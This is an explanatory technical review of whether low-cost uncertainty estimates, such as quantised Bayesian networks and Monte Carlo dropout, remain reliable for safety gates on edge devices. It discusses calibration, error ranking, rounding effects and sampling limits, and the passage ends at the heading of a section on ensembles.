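# Whether low-cost uncertainty estimates on edge devices are reliable enough for safety decisions

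## How an uncertainty estimate controls a decision on a small device

An edge device is a phone, embedded computer, wearable or microcontroller that runs a machine-learning model near the sensor, with limited memory, energy and computing power. Running the model there avoids network delay, works without a connection, and keeps recordings off other people's servers. A car camera can look for pedestrians this way, and a wristband can look for irregular heartbeats.

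All of these models make mistakes. Most can also attach an uncertainty estimate to each output, a number meant to show how likely the output is to be wrong, and a system can use that number to decide whether to act on the output. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) points out that Bayesian ways of estimating uncertainty typically require storing and running several models, which may be more than an edge device can handle. Engineers therefore approximate by storing the model in fewer bits, removing parts of it or drawing fewer samples. This also changes the uncertainty estimate, and engineers can tell only by testing whether it is still good enough for a safety decision.

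### The gate

A gate is the rule that turns the uncertainty estimate into an action. For each input, such as a camera frame, the model computes a prediction ("pedestrian") and the device computes an uncertainty score for it. The device compares the score with a threshold that engineers set earlier using labelled test data. If the score indicates low enough uncertainty, the system accepts the prediction and acts on it. Otherwise, it uses a fallback.

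Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe a selective classifier as a classifier *h* paired with a scoring function *g*. For an input *x* and a threshold τ, the system outputs *h*(*x*) when *g*(*x*, *h*) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Their *g* is a confidence score, so a high value favours acceptance. An uncertainty score reverses the scale, so a high value favours abstention.

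The fallback for an uncertain prediction depends on the application. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its camera network cannot confidently tell whether the road is clear. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes a medical-imaging system in which a person looks at every case the gate rejects. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) also allows for a second opinion from another system, which for a phone often means a larger model on a server. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Klein, 2025) adds a safe fallback mechanism, such as a controlled stop, and a request for more information. All of these have drawbacks. Using a server requires a connection,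 a doctor's review takes time, and a car that stops on a motorway creates a new hazard.

A gate's performance is measured by its coverage, the share of inputs it accepts, and its risk, the error rate among those accepted inputs. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the uncertainty score is informative, lowers risk too. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the threshold. One sets the highest tolerable risk and accepts as many inputs as possible within it. The other sets the coverage and makes the risk as low as possible. Safety engineers would normally start from the risk. Geifman and El-Yaniv took this approach in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their gate accepted almost 60% of the test images while guaranteeing, with 99.9% probability,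 that the network's five best guesses would miss the correct label for at most 2% of the accepted images.

### Where the score comes from

The cheapest score is already inside the classifier. A network with *K* classes ends in *K* raw numbers, its logits *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Softmax turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The largest, 0.87, is the softmax confidence. A designer can also use the entropy of the whole list, −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, which is low when one class dominates and high when the probabilities are spread out. Either score takes very little computation, but softmax confidence tends to be too high. Klein stresses that networks often give confident wrong answers on inputs unlike anything in their training data.

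The methods that need more computation make several predictions for one input and measure how much they differ. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off a random set of units each time. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution for each weight and draws a new set of weights for each run. A deep ensemble uses several networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

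The spread across runs provides information that a single softmax output does not. Suppose ten runs on a picture all return 50% cat and 50% dog. The predictions match, so the uncertainty comes from the picture itself, which is ambiguous. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. If five runs instead return 100% cat and the other five 100% dog, the average is still 50–50, with the same entropy, but the predictions conflict. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. Mutual information is the usual measure of it, calculated as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is zero in the first case and as large as it can be in the second. Klein notes that researchers still debate how far to trust this split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

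Single-pass methods try to get some of this uncertainty information from one run. One design gives a single network several output heads, trained to give different predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Another, the probabilistic forward pass, carries a mean and a variance through every layer of a Bayesian network instead of sampling.

| Score | What the device stores | Runs per input |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence or entropy | one set of weights | 1 |
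| Monte Carlo dropout | one set of weights | one per sample |
| Bayesian network with Gaussian weights | a mean and a variance for each weight | one per sample |
| Deep ensemble of *M* networks | *M* sets of weights | *M* |
| One network with several heads | one set of weights plus the extra heads | 1 |
| Probabilistic forward pass | a mean and a variance for each weight | 1 |

The number of runs is only a rough guide to time. Klein timed these methods on an ARM Cortex-A76, a general-purpose processor core for embedded systems, using a small image classifier and batches of 128 images. One ordinary network took 2.55 milliseconds per batch, an ensemble of ten took 25.49, and a single network with ten heads took 2.96. The probabilistic forward pass also needs only one run, but it took 61.92 milliseconds, more than twice as long as the ensemble, because its layers do more work and cannot use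 the standard optimised routines. On a single image it took 0.50 milliseconds, against 0.27 for the network with ten heads, so the slowdown depends heavily on whether the device processes images singly or in batches. The method also assumes that all values inside the network follow a Gaussian distribution. In an artificial case with high epistemic uncertainty, the method underestimated the mutual information by about 44% because of this assumption.

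### What fitting the device changes

Quantisation is the most common approximation. Networks normally hold their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers (FP32). Storing them as 8-bit integers (INT8) cuts the memory to a quarter and allows fast integer arithmetic, as *Edge AI for Automotive Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) explains. The standard scheme comes from Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*. An integer *q* stands for the real number

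*r* = *S*(*q* − *Z*)

where the scale *S* is the size of one step and the zero-point *Z* is the integer that stands for zero. To store a weight, the software divides it by the scale, rounds to the nearest whole number and adds the zero-point.

Suppose a layer's weights run from −0.512 to 0.508. Eight bits give 256 levels, or 255 steps, so each step (the scale) is 1.020 / 255 = 0.004. The zero-point, the integer that represents zero, is 128. A weight of 0.3137 divided by 0.004 is 78.4, which rounds to 78, so the device stores 78 + 128 = 206. In computation, that integer stands for 0.004 × (206 − 128) = 0.312. The weight has changed by 0.0017, and no weight in the layer can change by more than 0.002. With four bits there would be 15 steps, each 0.068 wide, and the largest error would be 17 times greater. An outlier also widens the steps. If one weight in the layer were 5, the eight-bit steps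 would be more than five times as wide, and every other weight would lose precision. *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference* (2018) explains that zero gets an exact integer because networks pad the borders of images with zeros, and the padding should not introduce errors.

Engineers can round a finished model (post-training quantisation) or train it further with the rounding simulated, so that the weights adapt to it (quantisation-aware training). Rounding a finished model takes minutes. Jacob and colleagues found that it works well enough for large models but causes significant accuracy drops in small ones, which are the kind used on small devices. Post-training quantisation uses a "calibration dataset", a sample of inputs used to determine how wide the ranges need to be. This is unrelated to the calibration of confidence discussed below.

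Rounding can change the confidence score without changing the predicted class, because the class depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on how far apart the logits are. If rounding turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 4.3, 2 and 0, the prediction stays the same but the confidence rises from 0.87 to 0.90. A gate with a threshold of 0.88 would then accept an input that it would have rejected without rounding. If the device stores the final probability in eight bits, the highest available values are 1, 0.996 and 0.992, so thresholds of 0.997 and 0.999 behave identically. In a Bayesian network, rounding also affects the width of each weight's distribution, which the next section covers.

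Pruning removes weights that contribute little. Engineers can set individual weights to zero, which usually preserves accuracy but saves time only with extreme sparsity or special software. They can instead remove whole neurons and channels, which makes the network smaller for any processor. For dropout and Bayesian networks, the obvious way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples, but this hurts some scores more than others. Klein found that the aleatoric part of the estimate settled after a few samples, whereas the mutual information became reliable only after many.

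An early exit is an extra output partway through a network. If the confidence there is high enough, the device stops and skips the remaining layers. Each exit has its own confidence threshold, and any of these thresholds can be set incorrectly. Engineers can also split a network across processors, for instance by running the first layers on a microcontroller and the rest on a phone or server. The two parts may then use different precision, and the device may compress the intermediate values before sending them.

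### Four properties of a score

People often call an uncertainty estimate "good" or "reliable" without saying what it does well. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) identifies four separate research fields that work on detecting failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. Four properties of the score matter for a gate, and a score can have one without the others.

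**Calibration** is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency of being right. Guo and colleagues put it this way: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. To measure it, they sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

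ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *n*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of predictions in bin *b* and *n* is the total. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, and *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) emphasises that a user can learn nothing from it about any single answer.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant *T* before the softmax. With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. When Guo and colleagues applied it to a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. Engineers choose *T* by minimising the cross-entropy, a penalty for giving the correct class a low probability, on labelled examples that the model did not train on. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows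 that this is an easy optimisation problem, and that the predicted class never changes because the order of the logits stays the same. The paper also notes that if the model gets every one of those examples right, the fit pushes its confidence towards 100%, which is a real risk when the set is small.

**Ranking of errors** means that wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty estimates than right ones. AUROC measures this. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

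A model that attaches 95% confidence to every output and is right 95% of the time has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and a tie counts as half. With any threshold on this score, the gate accepts either every input or none, so it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence scores can also rank answers well but be badly calibrated. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models that make identical predictions on 10,000 cases, with the probability of being right spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model's confidence equals that probability, and the other's compresses it into the range from 0.9 to 1. The ECE is 0.02 for the calibrated model and 0.45 for the compressed one, but the AUROC is 0.82 for both because they rank the cases in the same order. A gate with a threshold of 0.9 would accept a tenth of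 the calibrated model's answers, about 95% of them right. It would accept all of the other model's answers, and half would be wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.99 for that model would fix the problem, because the gate would then accept the same tenth of answers.

Rabanser and Papernot point out that with more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder inputs a little, because an input with one close rival class responds differently from an input with many distant ones. Bernhardt and colleagues' conclusion that temperature scaling only moves the threshold and has no effect on the ability to find errors is therefore slightly too strong, though the effect is small. In Rabanser and Papernot's CIFAR-100 experiments, temperature scaling improved the ECE but left the gate's distance from a perfect ranking largely unchanged, while ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most.

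**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection** means identifying inputs of a kind absent from the training data, such as an object of an unknown class. Researchers use AUROC here too, to measure how well a score separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. Interpreting an AUROC therefore requires knowing which two groups it compares. A score that detects OOD inputs well does not necessarily detect ordinary mistakes well. Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six sets of medical images. Other researchers had found several of these scores superior for OOD detection or calibration, but none of the nine consistently beat plain softmax confidence at finding errors on familiar images.

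The choice of comparison group can also make an uncertainty score look better than it is. In results on handwritten digits that Klein reproduces, an ordinary network's score separated clean digits from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.977. When the familiar images were ambiguous digits, the AUROC fell to 0.761, because ambiguous digits and unknown objects both produce low-confidence softmax outputs. An ensemble of five networks reached 0.939 on that harder comparison. Corrupted inputs can still belong to a known class, such as a pedestrian in fog, so a gate should reject the frame only if the model is likely to get it wrong.

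**Stability of a fixed threshold** means that a chosen threshold still gives the same coverage and risk after the inputs or the model change. Neither ECE nor AUROC measures this directly. Rabanser and Papernot studied changes in the inputs, using tissue images from a hospital outside the training data and artificially corrupted photographs, and found that the score became worse at identifying easy cases as the shift grew. Compression instead changes the model, while the inputs may stay the same.

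### One gate before and after compression

In an example with invented numbers, a classifier on an embedded computer classifies 10,000 inputs with 95% accuracy, getting 500 wrong. Engineers have set a threshold at which the gate accepts 8,000 of the inputs, including 80 with wrong answers. The risk is 1%, the most the safety requirement allows. They then compress the model without changing the threshold. The compressed model gives the same answers and ranks the inputs in the same order, but all its confidence values are slightly higher.

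| | Original model | Compressed model, same threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all inputs | 95% | 95% |
| Inputs accepted | 8,000 | 9,000 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 250 |
| Risk | 1.0% | 2.8% |
| Wrong answers sent to the fallback | 420 | 250 |

The extra 1,000 inputs were previously just below the threshold, and the model gets 170 of them (17%) wrong. The gate now lets through more than three times as many errors as before, but a test report with only accuracy and AUROC would show no change.

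The repair is simple in this example because the order of the inputs is intact. The engineers can raise the threshold until the gate accepts the same 8,000 inputs again, with the same 80 errors. Real compression usually changes the order too, and then no threshold restores exactly the same coverage and risk. To find the new threshold, the engineers also need enough labelled data to support a statistical guarantee, since a count of 80 errors in one sample is itself an estimate. The device can still log its coverage without labels, and a jump from 80% to 90% on unchanged inputs would be a reason to take the gate out of service until someone has checked it.

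## Bayesian neural networks quantised to eight bits and below

Rounding slightly changes a network's answers. In a Bayesian neural network, it can also change how much the answers vary from run to run, which is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. A rounded network could stay accurate but lose most of this variation. Its gate would then accept unfamiliar inputs that it should reject, and an accuracy test would not detect the fault.

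### The extra numbers in a Bayesian network

An ordinary network has two kinds of number to round: weights, and activations, which are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer. The most common Bayesian design gives each weight a Gaussian distribution with a mean *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*. For every run, the device draws a random number *ε* from a standard Gaussian and computes the weight as

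*w* = *μ* + *σε*

Each weight's mean, standard deviation and random draw, the product *σε* and the finished weight must all fit into a few bits. *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Ferianc, Maji and colleagues, 2021) gives each of these values its own scale. The step for the random draws is 0.0236, so a signed 8-bit integer covers draws from about −3 to +3 and cuts off the rare ones beyond. According to their code notes, *quantised bayesian nets*, the software generates the random numbers in 32-bit floating point and then rounds them. A chip with only integer arithmetic would need another generator, and some experimental chips take their randomness from physical noise.

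Monte Carlo dropout keeps its weights fixed and gets its randomness from a mask of ones and zeros, which needs only one bit per unit. However, when the software switches off a share *p* of the units, it multiplies the others by 1/(1 − *p*) to keep the layer's total about the same, and this widens the range that the quantised activations must cover. With half the units off, the remaining activations double, so a layer with activations between 0 and 6 needs a grid from 0 to 12. With 3 bits (seven steps), each step grows from 0.86 to 1.71.

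A third method, stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (SGHMC), needs no random numbers on the device. The training software adds noise to the weights and saves a copy of them at intervals, and the device runs the saved copies one after another. Engineers can round the weights in each copy as they would in an ordinary network, but twenty copies take twenty times the memory of one.

### Small standard deviations on a uniform grid

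Suppose the standard deviations of the weights in one layer range from 0.001 to 0.1. A uniform 4-bit grid from 0 to 0.1 has 15 steps of about 0.0067 each, so any standard deviation below about 0.0033, half a step, rounds to zero. A weight whose standard deviation rounds to zero has the same value in every run and adds nothing to the uncertainty estimate.

Borras, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs*, use a uniform grid for the means but a logarithmic one for the standard deviations, because levels spaced by a constant ratio limit the relative rounding error. With sixteen levels from 0.001 to 0.1, each level is about 1.36 times the one before. A standard deviation of 0.002 rounds to 0.00185, an error of 8%, and no standard deviation in the range can be off by more than about 17%. Borras, Wu and colleagues also point out that the training calculations contain 1/*σ*²,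 which greatly magnifies any rounding error in a small *σ*.

The problem is much smaller with eight bits, because the uniform step is about 0.0004 and a standard deviation of 0.002 rounds to 0.00196. But an outlier can bring the problem back. If one weight in the layer had a standard deviation of 1, the 8-bit step would be 0.0039, and every standard deviation below about 0.002 would round to zero.

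When a device rounds each sampled weight, it can suppress the variation in some weights and exaggerate it in others, even if their standard deviations are stored exactly. For example, a layer's 4-bit weight grid might have steps of 0.068, and one of its weights a standard deviation of 0.01. If that weight's mean lies exactly on a grid level, the rounded weight changes only when a draw falls more than 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, which happens about once in 1,500 runs. If the mean lies halfway between two levels, the weight rounds to one or the other at random, and its standard deviation rises from 0.01 to 0.034.

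### The first broad test

Ferianc and colleagues tested all three methods (Gaussian weights, Monte Carlo dropout and SGHMC) against an ordinary network. For predicting numbers, they used six small UCI datasets, such as house prices and concrete strength. For images, they used a small network, LeNet-5, on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the deeper ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. Each prediction averaged 20 runs, and they repeated every experiment three times.

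Ferianc and colleagues used quantisation-aware training. After the normal Bayesian training, they trained each network for 10 more passes through the data with simulated rounding and a very small learning rate. Borras and colleagues later mistakenly described the study as post-training quantisation. The mistake matters to anyone planning to round a finished network and deploy it without further training, because Ferianc and colleagues did not test that.

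The networks' weights had 3 to 8 bits. Their activations had 3 to 7, because 8-bit activations risked overflow on the researchers' system. The result reported as "8-bit" therefore used 8-bit weights and 7-bit activations, and the researchers found no significant loss of accuracy or uncertainty quality at that precision. When they rotated, shifted or brightened the CIFAR-10 photographs, errors increased at the same rate in the quantised Bayesian networks as in the ordinary network, but the Bayesian networks' ECE rose far less.

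Lower precision eventually broke every method, at a point that depended on the task:

| Task | Where the Bayesian methods collapsed |
|---|---|
| UCI tables | SGHMC, at 3-bit activations or 4-bit weights |
| MNIST | Monte Carlo dropout, at 3-bit activations |
| CIFAR-10 | all three, at 4-bit activations or 3-bit weights |

The paper is inconsistent about the collapse at 3-bit weights on CIFAR-10, because a caption in its appendix lists Monte Carlo dropout as an exception. Even so, rounding activations generally did more harm than rounding weights, and the deeper network failed sooner as precision fell. Ferianc and colleagues attribute dropout's failure on MNIST to the 1/(1 − *p*) correction. They argue that SGHMC is sensitive because its weights are more spread out than those of the other methods.

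The researchers did not time these networks on a device. They expected Bayesian networks to run two to four times faster at eight bits, as ordinary networks do, and noted that going below eight bits would bring a speed benefit only on a custom chip. On ordinary hardware, a 4-bit network mainly saves storage.

### Why rising entropy is weak evidence

Ferianc and colleagues also make the stronger claim that quantisation leaves the quality of the uncertainty unaffected or even improves it. Part of their evidence is that the average entropy of the Bayesian networks' predictions on unfamiliar images rose as the number of bits fell. The unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) for the digit networks and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 networks. The rise seems to be an improvement, because it means the networks became less sure about images they had never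 learned to classify.

However, a broken network can do the same. Suppose rounding has damaged a ten-class network so badly that it returns a probability of 0.1 for every class, whatever the input. The entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30, the highest value possible, for both clothing and ordinary digits, so no threshold can separate them. As with the model that was always 95% confident, the ECE would not expose the fault, because confidence and accuracy are both 10% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit.

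When Monte Carlo dropout collapsed on MNIST, Ferianc and colleagues described "complete and rightful uncertainty" on the unfamiliar clothing images or the test set. A digit classifier should be completely uncertain about clothing, but it is useless if it is just as uncertain about digits. A safety system that depended on it would always be in fallback mode.

The claim has better support at moderate precision. In the MNIST experiments, entropy on clothing images rose while entropy on ordinary digits stayed flat until close to the smallest bit-width, so the gap between them widened on average. On CIFAR-10, the networks also became less confident about ordinary photographs as their accuracy fell, and their ECE on these images rose. Even on MNIST, the ECE rose for SGHMC and the Gaussian networks because their uncertainty grew faster than their errors, so a gate with a fixed threshold would have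 started rejecting correct answers.

Averages also don't show how individual inputs rank, which a gate depends on. Ferianc and colleagues report error, ECE, entropy and a likelihood score, but no AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar images. Their results are good evidence that 8-bit rounding barely changes these averages, but they don't show whether it changes the ranking.

Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) tested Monte Carlo dropout more directly in *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*. They trained classifiers on heart recordings with one group of diseases left out, then measured how well mutual information picked out recordings of the missing group. They repeated this for four disease groups. They rounded the trained networks without further training, but kept the last part of each in floating point. The best average AUROC was 0.706 with a choice of 32-bit and 8-bit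 versions and 0.703 with 8-bit versions only, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs.

Rounding therefore did almost no damage to the scores here, but they were already weak, with an AUROC of about 0.70. Ibrahim and colleagues also computed them on a PC and assumed that the microcontroller would produce the same ones.

### Rounding a finished network

Subedar, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) quantised the networks after training in *Quantization of Bayesian Neural Networks and Its Effect on Quality of Uncertainty*. According to Borras and colleagues, the method stored the means in eight bits and the standard deviations in as little as one bit, and also rounded the random draws. Accuracy and calibration on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were maintained, and the quality of the uncertainty did not fall substantially even when the test images had shifted.

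This result is surprising after the example of the vanishing standard deviations, because one bit allows only two values. It is possible if neither value is zero, because every weight then still varies, though by a less precise amount. The spread of the final prediction comes from many thousands of weights, so errors in individual standard deviations may partly cancel out. If that explanation is right, zeros do more harm than imprecision, and engineers should check how many standard deviations were rounded to zero, which takes seconds and needs no labelled data.

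Three of the same researchers then worked on a larger version at Intel. Lin, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Quantization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, describe how to convert a trained Bayesian network to INT8, using a procedure built into Intel's open-source library Bayesian-Torch. On ImageNet, the INT8 version of a 50-layer Bayesian network processed up to 6.9 times as many images per second as the 32-bit version and used a quarter of the memory. Intel's *A Quantization Framework for Bayesian Deep Learning* reports a negligible loss of accuracy and no loss in the calibration of the network's uncertainty.

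The speed figure may not carry over to an edge device, because Intel measured it on a server processor with special instructions for multiplying 8-bit matrices. Intel also used only one Monte Carlo sample per image, but estimating epistemic uncertainty requires measuring how much several samples disagree. If the time grows in proportion to the number of runs, 20 INT8 runs still take almost three times as long as one 32-bit run.

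Intel's medical test is more informative because it includes a gate. The researchers trained a network to sort microscope images of colorectal tissue into eight classes, using 4,000 images for training and 1,000 for testing. The system refers its most uncertain cases to an expert. To reach 99.5% accuracy on the rest, it had to refer:

| Network | Share referred | Images out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
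| Ordinary | 27.5% | 275 |
| Bayesian, 32-bit | 6% | 60 |
| Bayesian, INT8 | 8.5% | 85 |

The INT8 network is far better than the ordinary one, but quantisation increased the expert's workload by about 40%. These numbers do not quite support Intel's statement that quantisation left the quality of the uncertainty unaffected. The INT8 network improved the referral rate by 69% over the ordinary network. Intel credits it with 78%, which is the 32-bit network's figure.

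The increase is uncertain because, at 99.5% accuracy, each Bayesian network makes only about five mistakes on the images it keeps. The referral rate therefore depends on where a few errors fall in the ranking, and one badly ranked image could account for much of the gap. The comparison also uses a separate threshold for each network. A team that kept the 32-bit threshold after rounding could get a different referral rate and accuracy.

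Intel also tested the networks on 1,000 breast lymph-node images from Camelyon17 to see whether predictive uncertainty could separate familiar from unfamiliar tissue. The 32-bit Bayesian network reached an AUROC of 0.83. The ordinary network reached 0.41, which is worse than chance, because it tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar tissue. Intel says quantisation had little effect on the Bayesian result but gives no number for the INT8 network in the text.

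### Three places to round, down to two bits

Borras and colleagues distinguished between rounding the stored distributions and rounding the weights drawn from them. Rounding only the means and standard deviations saves memory but doesn't reduce computation, because the drawn weights stay in floating point. Rounding only the drawn weights allows integer arithmetic if the activations are integers too. Their main method rounds both. With four bits for each mean and four for each standard deviation, a Bayesian weight takes 8 bits instead of 64, the same as a weight in an ordinary INT8 network.

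The test set, Dirty-MNIST, contains clean digits and ambiguous digits that look like two numbers at once, and clothing images serve as the unfamiliar inputs. A good epistemic score should pick out the clothing, while a good aleatoric score should pick out the ambiguous digits. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 100 units. It was trained with simulated rounding and tested with 100 samples per image.

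| Rounded values | Bits | Accuracy | AUROC, clothing | AUROC, ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 97.55% | 0.847 | 0.970 |
| Means and standard deviations | 4 | 97.39% | 0.846 | 0.965 |
| | 3 | 96.51% | 0.931 | 0.941 |
| Drawn weights | 4 | 97.66% | 0.754 | 0.962 |
| | 3 | 97.26% | 0.779 | 0.959 |
| | 2 | 96.35% | 0.599 | 0.947 |
| Both | 4 | 97.34% | 0.864 | 0.962 |
| | 3 | 96.80% | 0.747 | 0.949 |
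| | 2 | 10.45% | (0.933) | (0.784) |

Borras and colleagues conclude that Bayesian networks can go down to four bits with minimal loss, and the 4-bit result for their main method fits that conclusion. The other results are less consistent. Rounding only the sampled weights to four bits cut the AUROC for clothing from 0.847 to 0.754, with no loss of accuracy. Rounding the stored distributions as well should not help, yet the AUROC was 0.864 when both were rounded. Going from four bits to three raised the AUROC in two of the three methods. The table gives one value for each setting and does not show how much the results vary between training runs. Differences of this size in both directions suggest that the variation is large, so it would be risky to treat the 0.864 as proof that four bits are safe.

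The row for 2-bit drawn weights shows most clearly why checking accuracy alone is not enough. The network still classifies 96.35% of the digits correctly, about one percentage point below full precision, but its epistemic score is only slightly better than chance at detecting images of clothing.

When everything is quantised to two bits, the network is no more accurate than random guessing, yet its AUROC for clothing is 0.933, the highest in the table. Borras and colleagues crossed out that figure and marked the network as collapsed. AUROC can be this high even when all the scores lie in a very narrow range. A gate built on this network could reject most of the clothing, but the network would still misread nine in ten digits. Accuracy and AUROC each reveal a failure that the other does not.

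The collapse at two bits also helps to explain the 1-bit result of Subedar and colleagues. They kept the means at eight bits, while Borras and colleagues reduced the precision of both the means and the standard deviations. The means probably need more precision than the standard deviations. If 12 bits are available for each weight, using eight for the mean and four for the standard deviation might therefore work better than using six for each, although neither study tested that.

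Borras and colleagues also advise using a smooth activation function called SoftPlus and limiting the weights to the range from −1 to 1. With 7-bit drawn weights, SoftPlus kept clothing and ambiguous digits apart, while the standard ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, left them mixed together. Limiting the weights helped particularly in networks without bias terms.

However, they left the activations in floating point, and Ferianc and colleagues had found activations to be more sensitive to quantisation than weights. A network with 4-bit weights and full-precision activations cannot run in pure integer arithmetic, and the collapse of ResNet-18 at 4-bit activations gives reason to doubt that the 4-bit result would hold if the activations were quantised too. Rounding the inputs can also cause errors, and Wu (2025), in *Multi-Level Quantization of Stochastic Variational Inference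 based Bayesian Neural Networks*, the master's thesis behind this work, had to develop a special coding to limit them.

### The cost of drawing few samples

A device can save far more time by drawing fewer samples than by rounding, and the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty suffers directly. For *L* runs with predictions *p*₁ to *p*_L and average *p̄*, mutual information is the average distance between each prediction and the mean prediction:

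MI = (1/*L*) Σₗ KL(*p*ₗ ‖ *p̄*), where KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σₖ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ / *q*ₖ)

*Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds for any set of predictions and that mutual information is zero only when they are all identical. With one run, the prediction is its own average, so mutual information is zero for every input.

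The mutual information also cannot exceed ln *L*, where *L* is the number of runs. The average *p̄* gives each run's prediction a weight of 1/*L*, so no class probability in a single run can be more than *L* times its average, and the logarithm in the formula is therefore at most ln *L*. *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) leads to the same limit by another argument: the mutual information equals the information that the outcome carries about which run produced it, which is at most ln *L* when the *L* runs are equally likely.

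In the earlier cat-and-dog example, where the runs split evenly between two certain answers, the true mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69. If the device draws only runs that agree, its estimate is zero and the gate detects no epistemic uncertainty.

| Runs | Highest possible mutual information | Chance that all runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | certain |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1 in 2 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 1 in 16 |
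| 10 | 2.30 | 1 in 512 |
| 20 | 3.00 | 1 in 524,288 |

(The number of classes sets a second ceiling, which is 0.69 for two classes and 2.30 for ten.)

A threshold chosen using one number of runs can fail completely with another. Suppose engineers use 20 runs on a workstation and decide to reject any input with a mutual information above 0.8. If the device has time for only two runs, its estimate can never exceed 0.69, so the gate accepts every input. Smaller reductions in the number of runs also lower the estimate on average. When the runs differ only slightly, the average estimate from *L* runs is about (1 − 1/*L*) times the true value, so it is 5% too low with 20 runs, 20% with five and 50% with two. Engineers can correct a threshold for this average shortfall, but not for random error on an individual input.

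The published results therefore apply to the number of samples used, which is 20 for Ferianc and colleagues and 100 for Borras and colleagues. Drawing 100 samples would take too much time or energy on most edge devices. Ibrahim and colleagues measured the time and energy needed for 10 to 30 dropout runs on a microcontroller board with a 150 MHz processor. One of their 8-bit classifiers took 5.36 seconds and 52.53 millijoules to score a ten-second heart recording, and the board's neural accelerator cut the energy to 3.85 millijoules. The full-width versions in their second experiment took 41 to 61 seconds per recording on the main processor, too slow to keep up with the signal. These figures exclude the calculation of mutual information.

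Ibrahim and colleagues' alternative was a small separate network that checks each recording first and runs the classifier only if the recording is similar to the training data. Together, the two networks used 1.93 to 6.99 millijoules per recording on the main processor, and they matched or beat dropout's share of correct decisions in three of the four disease settings. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the thresholds afterwards using the test data, which inflates the results of all the methods they compared.

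Other researchers have tried to reduce or avoid the sampling. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) develops estimators intended to approximate the same dropout quantities with less computation. In *Sampling-Free Learning of Bayesian Quantized Neural Networks*, Su, Cvitkovic and Huang learn a distribution directly over weights that can take only a few values, and compute predictions from it without drawing samples. Ferianc and colleagues object that this method does not work with modern designs such as ResNet and would in practice need a custom chip.

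More samples and more bits only bring the device's uncertainty score closer to the original network's score, which may itself be poor. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information measures conflict between the sampled models more than ignorance. If all of them make the same confident mistake about an unfamiliar object, mutual information is zero however many runs the device makes. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) found cases where the score was misleading even without quantisation. For small networks trained on large datasets, a common combination on edge devices, epistemic uncertainty was lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones (AUROC below 0.5), an error that lossless quantisation would preserve.

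## Ensembles small enough for a microcontroller

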